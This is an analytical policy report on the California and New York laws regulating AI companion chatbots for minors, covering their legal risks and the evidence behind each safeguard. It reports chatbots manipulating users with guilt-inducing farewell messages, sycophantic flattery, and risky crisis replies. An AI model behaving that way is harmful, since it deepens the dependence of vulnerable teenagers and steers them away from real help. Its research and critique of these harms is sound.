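The median time from death to enactment is 17.5 months for the AI companion laws, compared with 26 months for the 15 earlier laws on product safety, crime, online abuse and social media. New York's 2025 law is the least closely tied to a particular death, and its supporters spoke mostly about emotional attachment in general.

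Counting from a death also understates how fast lawmakers acted, because the public learned of these deaths only when the families sued, in October 2024 and August 2025. Adam's Law came 13 months after the Raines' lawsuit. The legislature could move that fast partly because it had AB 1064 and the ballot measure to work from.

### Who shaped the laws

Bereaved parents made the public case for the bills. Megan Garcia, Sewell's mother, supported SB 243, and Matthew and Maria Raine called the law named after their son a "much needed step forward". In New York, Bores said that lawmakers had to act to prevent deaths like Adam's (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). LaCasse reported that Hochul read at the signing from a letter by a Californian mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot.

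Common Sense Media had more influence on the text than anyone outside the legislatures. It sponsored AB 1064, worked on the ballot measure with OpenAI, supported SB 1119, and helped develop New York's bill with the state's attorney general, Letitia James. It also campaigned for the New York bill with a fact sheet, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). James helped write a law that she would enforce, which may explain why the final version gives her so much power.

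State attorneys general also influenced California. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to the main chatbot companies asking for 16 safeguards, including independent audits and measures against sycophancy. The Assembly committee marked which of these safeguards SB 1119 would put into law.

No major chatbot maker was listed by name as a supporter or opponent of SB 1119 in July 2026. Their trade associations, including TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, and they got several of the changes they wanted. OpenAI's work on the ballot measure is the clearest case of a large company backing such rules.

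Companies had meanwhile begun to change their products. The committee's list shows how much they changed before any of the child-specific rules passed in 2026 took effect.

- Character.AI backed its ban on under-18s with age checks, and added crisis resources and screen time notices.
- OpenAI let parents with linked accounts switch off memory and chat history, in addition to its distress warnings.
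- Meta gave parents summaries of their children's chats and let them set daily limits.
- Google tightened its content rules for teenagers who use Gemini.
- Snap let parents restrict its chatbot.
- xAI introduced a children's mode.

OpenAI announced its parental warnings in September 2025, 22 months before Adam's Law will require anything similar, and they go further than the law does. Lawsuits and publicity probably prompted these changes more than legislation did. But a company can withdraw a voluntary safeguard at any time, and a smaller rival may never offer one. The laws may contribute most by setting a minimum for the whole industry and making companies' promises enforceable.

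### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment question is new because no person writes a chatbot's individual replies. In May 2025, the judge in Garcia v. Character Technologies, the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The Assembly committee's staff overstated this ruling when they wrote that she had rejected the company's First Amendment defence, because she left the question open. The ruling also came from a single trial judge, and because the case has settled, no appeals court will review it.

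Committee staff argue that the states have a strong legal case. In a separate opinion in a 2024 social media case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that a company's claim to free speech protection weakens as an AI system makes more of the decisions itself. Engineers train a language model on examples rather than writing its sentences, so its replies may not express anyone's views. The law professor Cass Sunstein argues that the AI itself, like a toaster, has no free speech rights.

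The staff also quote the law professor Eugene Volokh and his co-authors, who wrote in 2023 that AI programs have no self to express. But their article concludes that the First Amendment probably does protect AI output, mainly because users have a right to read it and to use it in their own speech. Sunstein himself accepts that restricting an AI can violate people's rights. The argument from users' rights is harder for the states to answer because it does not depend on the chatbot or the company having anything to say.

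If courts treat the output as speech, different parts of the laws would face different tests. Time limits, notifications and memory settings apply whatever the chatbot says, so they would probably get the more lenient review. A ban on expressing romantic interest or a personal opinion depends on what the chatbot says, so a state would have to show that the restriction was needed. That would be fairly easy for a ban on encouraging suicide, and committee staff point out that an adult who said such things to a child could face legal action. It would be much harder for a ban on flattery, because the evidence that flattery harms teenagers is thin. Both laws allow the rest to stand if a court strikes down one part.

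Required notices that a chatbot is not human look more likely to survive in court than health warnings, because nobody disputes that a chatbot is a machine. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include large technology companies, has challenged New York's planned labels warning that social media harms mental health, a claim that is disputed. It argues that the state is forcing companies to voice the state's message. A court has blocked a similar Colorado measure, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

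Recent rulings on other laws offer limited guidance. In June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its social media restrictions for minors. *Netchoice stories*, by Masnick and Gellis, attributes the decision to moral panic. Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images survived a first challenge from xAI in September. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that the judge refused to block the law mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, so the ruling offers little insight into the free speech question. xAI has appealed.

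*NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that NetChoice also sued in November over New York's SAFE for Kids Act, a 2024 law on addictive feeds. The suit matters for chatbots because the new companion law borrows the older law's age-checking rules. If those rules are not in effect, the companion law requires operators to use another reasonable method. It could therefore keep working even if NetChoice wins, though opponents might then raise the same objections to its age checks. Nobody appears to have challenged either state's companion law directly by early December 2026.

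### Vague words

A court can also strike down a law if people cannot tell what it forbids. New York's law is more vulnerable to this challenge because it does not define "flattery", "sycophancy" or "personal opinions". If a 15-year-old asks which of two essay openings is better and the chatbot replies "I prefer the second", it has arguably given an opinion. "Great work" might be flattery. A tutoring program may imply a professional relationship just by tutoring.

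Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026)). New York's attorney general can issue rules to clarify the law, but has little time before it takes effect. Cautious companies may bar minors from their chatbots, and concern about that result led Newsom to veto AB 1064.

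California's wording is also open to argument, since people will disagree about when praise is excessive. But an operator only has to take reasonable measures, so one overenthusiastic reply would not normally break the law. In New York, by contrast, a feature counts as unsafe if it produces a forbidden reply "at any point".

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could make much of this irrelevant by overriding, or "pre-empting", state law. According to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), the White House was offering in June 2026 to support federal child safety legislation, including KOSA and age verification, in return for a block on state AI laws. The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of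 state laws*, 2026).

The Obernolte and Trahan draft may not cover companion laws. It covers state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and companion laws mostly regulate products that companies offer to the public. An operator could argue that a limit on flattery does target development, because the operator can comply only by changing how it trains the model. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws told officials not to seek pre-emption of child safety rules, which suggests that companion laws are less likely targets than other state AI laws. The greater risk is that a weak federal chatbot standard replaces stronger state ones. Supporters of the House package say it leaves states free to go further.

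Section 230 is probably less of an obstacle than it was for the victims who sued Backpage, because it covers what users post, and a chatbot generates its own replies.

### Who can sue

In California, the attorney general and other public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a company negligently left the time limits off for 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue over the crisis protocol, default settings, notices and listed behaviours. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Families cannot use this right to enforce the risk assessments, the audits or the duty to keep a dead child's conversations.

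Private claims over harm to minors are now weaker in one respect. SB 243 allows an injured person to claim at least $1,000 per violation without proving how much the injury cost, but the rules for minors have moved to Adam's Law, under which a child recovers only actual damages. Parents whose child has died would presumably rely on ordinary wrongful death claims, which Adam's Law leaves intact, as the Raines are doing.

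New York's new law leaves enforcement to the attorney general. An early version would have let individuals sue, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50, but the final text does not. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data. The law has no rule on whether each forbidden reply counts as a separate violation. If each one does, 10,000 flattering replies could bring penalties of up to $250 million, so the law's effect will depend heavily on which cases the attorney general chooses to bring.

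## Do the AI companion laws act on the suspected causes?

Together, the California and New York laws address all seven ways that families and states allege a chatbot can contribute to a death. The requirements with the best evidence behind them change what the chatbot does, such as stopping it from discussing methods of suicide. Notices and helpline referrals, which lawmakers adopted first, depend on a distressed child to act on them, and many people in distress do not. The rules for children start in 2027, so most of the evidence comes from adults or from other products, such as search engines, games and gambling sites.

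### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

SB 243, New York's 2025 law and Adam's Law all require some notice that the user is talking to a machine. The notice is meant to weaken the user's attachment to it. This is active protection, because it works only if the child reads the notice and feels differently as a result.

Sewell Setzer had already seen such notices. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Character.AI displayed a line above every chat reminding users that the characters' words were made up.

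In February 2026 Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in an opinion paper that mandatory reminders may fail or do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case. People in relationships with chatbots generally know they are talking to a machine, and many confide in it because it won't judge them or gossip. A reminder might therefore encourage them to confide more, which tends to deepen attachment. It might also make an isolated person feel more alone. They also worry, according to the Milwaukee radio station WUWM, that people may tell a chatbot things that the law would protect if they told a doctor or lawyer.

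The worry about loneliness has some support. One companion user in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) described feeling sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be no one else. But neither that study nor the opinion paper tested whether a reminder makes anyone feel worse.

The best experiment on such notices concerns politics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Participants who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's view on a 100-point scale. Those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label moved 13.1 points and felt no less warmly towards the chatbot. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but 98 to 99 percent of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI.

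A third group saw a notice that also revealed the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and to hide that aim, and their views moved only 6.3 points. A notice may therefore work better if it contains something the reader doesn't know. Teenagers might not know, for example, that the company profits when they keep talking. But this experiment did not test attachment, teenagers or repeated use.

Reminders make more sense for young children and for chatbots that claim to be people. Minnesota's attorney general, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warned that some products do this. But both states now forbid chatbots from making that claim to children, which deals with the problem more directly than reminders do.

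### Break reminders and time limits

Break reminders and time limits are both meant to shorten conversations, because safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows and heavy use may take time away from other people. A reminder is active protection because the child has to act on it, while a time limit is passive if the child can't override it.

Evidence from gambling suggests reminders have little effect. In 2014 Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths studied an online casino that began showing a message to people who had played 1,000 slot games in a row. About 1 percent stopped at that point, compared with about 0.1 percent before the casino introduced the message.

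Limits that users can dismiss also have little effect. TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, but they could enter a passcode to continue. In a test, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024.

Limits work better when people want them. In a trial with about 2,000 American adults by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, participants who could set limits on their own phone apps cut their use by about 16 percent. David Zendle and colleagues found no fall in heavy gaming after China imposed limits on children's playing time in 2019, but their data covered players of all ages, so they could have missed an effect confined to children.

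California's limits are harder to evade than TikTok's because only a parent can change them. They would probably have affected Adam Raine, since his family's amended complaint alleges he was sending about 300 messages a day by the month he died. But the two-hour daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a teenager can use up the time on one company's chatbot and then move to another's.

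It is also unclear how much harm shorter use would prevent. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) supports limits, because it found that companionship may deepen through sustained interaction alone, even when users disclose little. In contrast, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that a companion chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. The trial randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the chatbot or playing word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). But ten minutes a day is far below California's limit, so the trial cannot show what happens to a teenager who talks for four hours.

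The statute also has no exception for a child who is in crisis when the hour runs out. An operator would have to design one, or at least keep the helpline on the screen.

### Memory off by default

Switching memory off is a passive measure that targets attachment. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about teenagers and AI companions, cites research in which memory, personalisation and repeated conversation created a sense of mutual attachment, even in users who understood that the system was artificial. This mechanism is plausible, but the research does not show what happens when a company removes memory from an existing relationship.

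The rule does less about long conversations. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the enacted text of Adam's Law does not count reopening a stored conversation as memory, as long as the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. A 16-year-old like Adam could therefore return to the same conversation every day for months.

OpenAI's later tests suggest that memory can also protect a child. Without a safety exception like California's, a chatbot in New York might have to treat a worrying question as if the child had not mentioned suicide the day before.

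### What the chatbot may say

The bans on chatbot flattery, romance and claims of emotion protect users without requiring them to do anything, and they act on sycophancy and attachment at the source. Experiments have shown that a sycophantic reply can change an adult's judgement, but nobody knows how much a teenager's risk falls when a chatbot stops flattering them.

Guingrich and Graziano's trial offers a reason to restrict chatbots' claims of emotion. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. But the people who most wanted company were the most likely to see it that way, so some users will probably attribute feelings to a chatbot that never claims any.

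The evidence is stronger for California's rule against discouraging a child from taking a break. Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells to companion apps and found that the chatbot answered roughly four in ten with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with adults, such messages increased the amount people wrote after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. A company can find these replies in its logs and stop the chatbot from sending them, and an auditor can check that it has.

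Companies can reduce sycophancy too, but users may object. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a model it described as less sycophantic. So many people complained that OpenAI restored the older model for paying subscribers within days.

Recent tests suggest that California's rule against encouraging emotional reliance may matter most after a child has refused a helpline.

### Helpline referral

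A referral deals with a chatbot's failure to direct a distressed user to people who can help. It is active protection because the child has to make the call.

The large general-purpose chatbots now give the referrals that the laws ask for. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September. Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7 percent of conversations it came in the first reply. Smaller companion apps may do worse. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an earlier test in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps, and more than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky.

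Nepal's team then had the simulated user refuse help up to ten times. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01. But Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply after a refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 2 percent. No one knows which approach helps more. Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's support. Of the replies that did urge outside help, only 2 percent asked what was stopping the user from seeking it.

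Refusals are a common response, but neither state's law specifies what should happen after one. The simulated user had no stated age, and the researchers tested the models without the extra safeguards that a consumer app may add, so a teenager's experience could differ.

Evidence on whether people follow referrals comes mostly from search engines and helplines' own websites.

- Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, found no measurable change in later searches among people who saw a helpline notice on Bing or Google, and no sign of harm. They could not see whether anyone phoned.
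- *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* reports that many people engaged with a prevention advert even though a helpline banner was probably already on the page, and that many then called from the advert's landing page.
- Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, randomly assigned people with severe suicidal thoughts to see either general advice or a message answering their own reason for not calling. About a third of each group then used a direct link to the helpline. The tailored message did not raise that share, though it did make people say they were more likely to call later.

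The Dutch result is somewhat encouraging for California. Normally fewer than 10 percent of people who take the helpline's online self-test go on to its contact page. In the trial, everyone who finished had to choose between a button for the helpline and a button to leave. Adam's Law similarly lets operators connect a child directly to a crisis line. The comparison is loose, because people in the trial had volunteered, but it suggests a button is better than a phone number in a paragraph of text.

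Only 44 percent of the suicidal or distressed callers whom the American lifeline referred for further care went on to receive it, according to a study in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*. A chatbot or platform could also offer some help on the spot. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* cites a randomised trial with 2,452 adolescents, in which a single online session of 20 to 30 minutes worked better than a comparison session. The benefit for depression three months later was small, but teenagers can complete such a session without phoning a stranger.

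### Information about methods

Stopping a chatbot from explaining suicide methods, a form of passive protection, has the strongest general support of any measure in these laws, although the support comes from outside AI. Cheng and Yom-Tov cite systematic reviews which found that restricting access to methods, including knowledge about them, is crucial to preventing suicide.

California's Adam's Law requires operators to take measures against "encouraging" self-harm, among other things, but a chatbot can answer a factual question about self-harm without encouraging it. The state's older SB 243 goes further by requiring a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content. New York's ban covers "facilitating" suicide as well as promoting it.

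### Telling a parent

Adam's parents have said they learned of his conversations with ChatGPT only after he died. A parent who knows about such conversations can stay with a child and make the home safer, which a helpline cannot do. An alert is active protection because it depends on the parent linking an account and responding well.

Schools have used similar alerts for years. In a 2023 RAND study by Lynsay Ayer and colleagues, school staff said monitoring software had identified at-risk students they would otherwise have missed. The researchers also found very little data on how accurate the software was or whether it did harm. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that officials in one Kansas district judged almost two-thirds of about 1,200 alerts to be false alarms or otherwise of no concern.

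False alarms are hard to avoid because few users are in crisis at any one time. Suppose 15 of 10,000 teenagers are in crisis, the rate OpenAI estimates for all its users in a week. A detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would produce about 14 correct alerts and 100 wrong ones. Many parents would accept that, since a needless conversation does much less harm than a missed crisis.

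Notifying a parent is riskier in an abusive home. In a 2021 survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 11 percent of American high school students said that a parent or other adult at home had physically abused them during the pandemic. Adam's Law has an exception for dangerous homes, but an operator would have to work out from the child's messages whether it applies. The option of connecting the child to a crisis line instead weakens the law for most families, but it gives operators a safer choice in these cases.

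Alerts may also discourage teenagers from confiding. In a 1997 experiment by Carol Ford and colleagues, 562 Californian high school students listened to a recording of a doctor's appointment. When the doctor promised confidentiality, about 47 percent said they would disclose sensitive information, compared with 39 percent when the doctor did not mention it. Adam's Law requires operators to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified. This warning is fair to children, but some of those who most need help may stop confiding because of it.

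### Parental controls

Few parents use controls they have to set up. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate in January 2024 that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States and that about 400,000 of them, or 2 percent, had linked their accounts to a parent's. If linking were as rare on chatbots, parental alerts would not cover 98 percent of children.

California sensibly makes the strict settings the default, so they protect the child even if the parents do nothing. People tend to keep default settings, and Meta said in 2025 that 97 percent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions it places on teenagers' accounts. More parents may also link their accounts, because a teenager who wants more than two hours a day will have to ask a parent to do so.

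Default safety settings help only if they work. The former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and several research and campaign groups examined 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers in 2025 and judged 30 of them ineffective or no longer available. Meta disputed the findings.

### Risk assessments, audits and lawsuits

These three requirements do not protect a child directly. They give companies reasons to find and fix faults.

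Nepal's team gives good reason to assess each new version of a chatbot. In all five pairs of consecutive versions they tested, the newer one stopped making referrals sooner, and referral persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs. But an assessment that looked only at the first reply would have passed every chatbot. Adam's Law largely lets operators choose their own tests, though an operator that relies only on public benchmarks must justify doing so.

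The accuracy of an audit depends heavily on who pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a trial with 473 polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and those factories polluted less.

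Adam's Law lets the company choose and pay its auditor. It bars financial ties between the two and payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The audit report must describe how the company tested whether its safeguards work, so it can't pass just by having a policy.

Lawsuits seem to have prompted chatbot companies to act before the laws did, but the evidence that lawsuits make other products safer is weaker. The law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 2010 that studies of aircraft, cars and a vaccine had not found clear safety gains from product liability, and that much of the money goes to legal costs. They thought the case for product liability was weakest where regulation and publicity already gave companies strong reasons to be careful. Chatbot regulation is new, so that objection is weaker for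 chatbots for now.

### What teenagers might lose

Some teenagers use chatbots because they have no other source of support. A user in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) described crying to an AI character as "comforting in a way I couldn't get elsewhere", and said that standardised replies made the conversation feel inauthentic. Fewer than half of people contemplating suicide seek professional help before an attempt, according to *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement*. If chatbots become too cautious to discuss distress, some users may talk to no one.

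California tries to avoid this. Its list of forbidden behaviour allows a chatbot to give a child suitable information about abuse, neglect or bullying, and it forbids encouraging emotional reliance but not all emotional support. New York's rules against implying a relationship or asking unprompted questions about feelings leave less room for such help.

A sudden change could also hurt teenagers who are already attached. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) compares the distress of losing a bond with a chatbot to bereavement. On 1 July 2027, many Californian teenagers may open a familiar chatbot and find that its memory of them is gone. The law doesn't provide for a gradual change, but companies could warn users and phase in the change.

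Other teenagers will move to products outside the law. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published it for others to run, and no operator can then impose a time limit. Among the chatbots in Nepal's study, the typical open-weight model stopped making referrals after 0.47 refusals and the typical flagship after 2.61, though a gap that size could easily be due to chance. Britain's age checks led to a jump in VPN use, so some evasion is likely, but no one can yet estimate how much.

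### Critics and supporters

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) presents the industry-friendly case. It was written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies. Ambrose accepts that children need protection, and wants rules for conversations about suicide, better parental controls and a device setting that tells apps when the user is a child. But Ambrose opposes mandatory time limits and reliance on warning labels, and thinks lawmakers are scapegoating sycophancy. The objection to labels is well supported, but the claim about sycophancy is not, given the experiments on its effects.

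In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to who makes the decisions under the federal proposal, calling it a "one-size-fits-all mandate". Part of the objection also applies to California, where a 17-year-old whose parents refuse to link an account or would be unsafe to involve can't change any default setting. Only legally emancipated teenagers are exempt from needing a parent's approval.

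Supporters reply that leaving the matter to families has already failed. When Governor Newsom signed the 2026 child safety laws, he said parents "can't compete with the engineering, can't compete with the algorithms," DanvilleSanRamon reported. Common Sense Media argues that waiting is dangerous because so many teenagers use AI companions. Its *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* puts the share who have used them at nearly three-quarters, compared with half in Minnesota's report. The Raines said companies had released these products to children with "vastly inadequate protections", according to Senator Steve Padilla's office.

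James Steyer, who founded Common Sense Media, and Ambrose belong to different camps, but both expect little from warnings. Steyer dismissed SB 243, which relies on notices and referrals, as "basically a Nothing Burger" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

*Technological folie à deux*, which proposed that a chatbot and an ill user can reinforce each other's beliefs, identifies sycophancy, role-play and humanlike behaviour as particular risks for people who are isolated or already unwell. This clinical argument doesn't depend on population statistics, because a rule on these features could protect those users even if most teenagers never noticed a difference.

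### Requirement by requirement

| Requirement | Link it should break | Type of protection | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder that it is an AI | Attachment | Active | Weak; most users already know, and it may backfire |
| Break reminder | Long conversations | Active | Weak; tiny effect in gambling |
| One-hour and two-hour limits | Long conversations, heavy use | Passive | Mixed, from phones and games |
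| Memory off | Attachment | Passive | Plausible mechanism; may remove useful warnings |
| No flattery, romance or claimed emotion | Sycophancy, attachment | Passive | Good that sycophancy affects adults; effect on suicide unknown |
| No pressure to stay | Long conversations | Passive | Fairly good, from experiments with adults |
| No help with methods | Harmful information | Passive | Strong in suicide prevention generally; indirect for chatbots |
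| Helpline referral | Isolation from help | Active | Good that large chatbots comply; weak that users follow |
| Parental alert | Nobody acts | Active | Indirect, from schools; few accounts may be linked |
| Parental controls | Several | Active | Low uptake on social media |
| Risk assessment | Weakening safeguards | Passive, if the operator fixes what it finds | Indirect; newer versions can be worse |
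| Independent audit | Operator ignores its duties | Incentive for the operator | Good trial evidence from pollution, but only with independent payment |
| Right to sue | Operator ignores its duties | Incentive for the operator | Mixed, from other products |

### How many years would it take to see a fall in suicides?

To be detectable, a law's effect has to stand out from the chance variation in suicides from one year to the next. If *d* is the number of deaths a year before the law and *r* is the fall as a fraction, the number of years of data needed before the law, and again after it, is roughly

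7.84 × (2 − *r*) ÷ (*d* × *r*²).

The 7.84 comes from the usual standards in such studies, which are an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Because *r* is squared, halving the effect roughly quadruples the wait.

The California baseline is 150 suicides a year among people aged 14 to 18, which is an assumption and not an official count. The state's share of the national total by population would be about 230, but its suicide rate is below average. The national baseline can be the CDC's 2021 figure of 1,952.

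| Fall in suicides at ages 14 to 18 | Years needed before and after, California | Years needed before and after, whole country |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 5% | 41 | 4 |
| 2.3% | 189 | 15 |

The last row assumes that 24 percent of teenagers use a companion chatbot every week and that doing so raises their risk of suicide by 10 percent. Chatbots would then account for about 2.3 percent of teenage suicides. Showing that a law had removed all of that extra risk would take 189 years of Californian data from before the law and another 189 from after it. Even with 230 deaths a year, it would take more than 120 years of data on each side.

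These figures are optimistic because they leave out changes in other influences on suicide rates, such as the economy and mental health services. Comparing California with a similar state that has no such law would help to separate the law's effect from those influences, but it would roughly double the number of years needed, because the other state's figures also vary by chance.

A very large effect could be detected sooner. If weekly use doubled a teenager's risk of suicide, a fully effective law would cut suicides by about 19 percent, and three years of data from before and after the law would probably be enough to detect it. California's figures might therefore help rule out the most alarming estimates by mid-2030, if companies comply and teenagers do not simply switch products.

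Researchers could learn faster from events that are more common than deaths. If hospitals treat 50 young people for self-harm for every one who dies by suicide, detecting the same 2.3 percent fall would take about four years of data on each side of the law, though hospitals also change how they record cases. Unsafe chatbot replies are even more common, and a company could measure a fall in them within weeks.

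California will begin to collect one such measure in July 2027, when SB 243 requires operators to start filing annual reports with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports must include the number of crisis referrals, but that number will rise if more users are in distress or if chatbots get better at detecting it.
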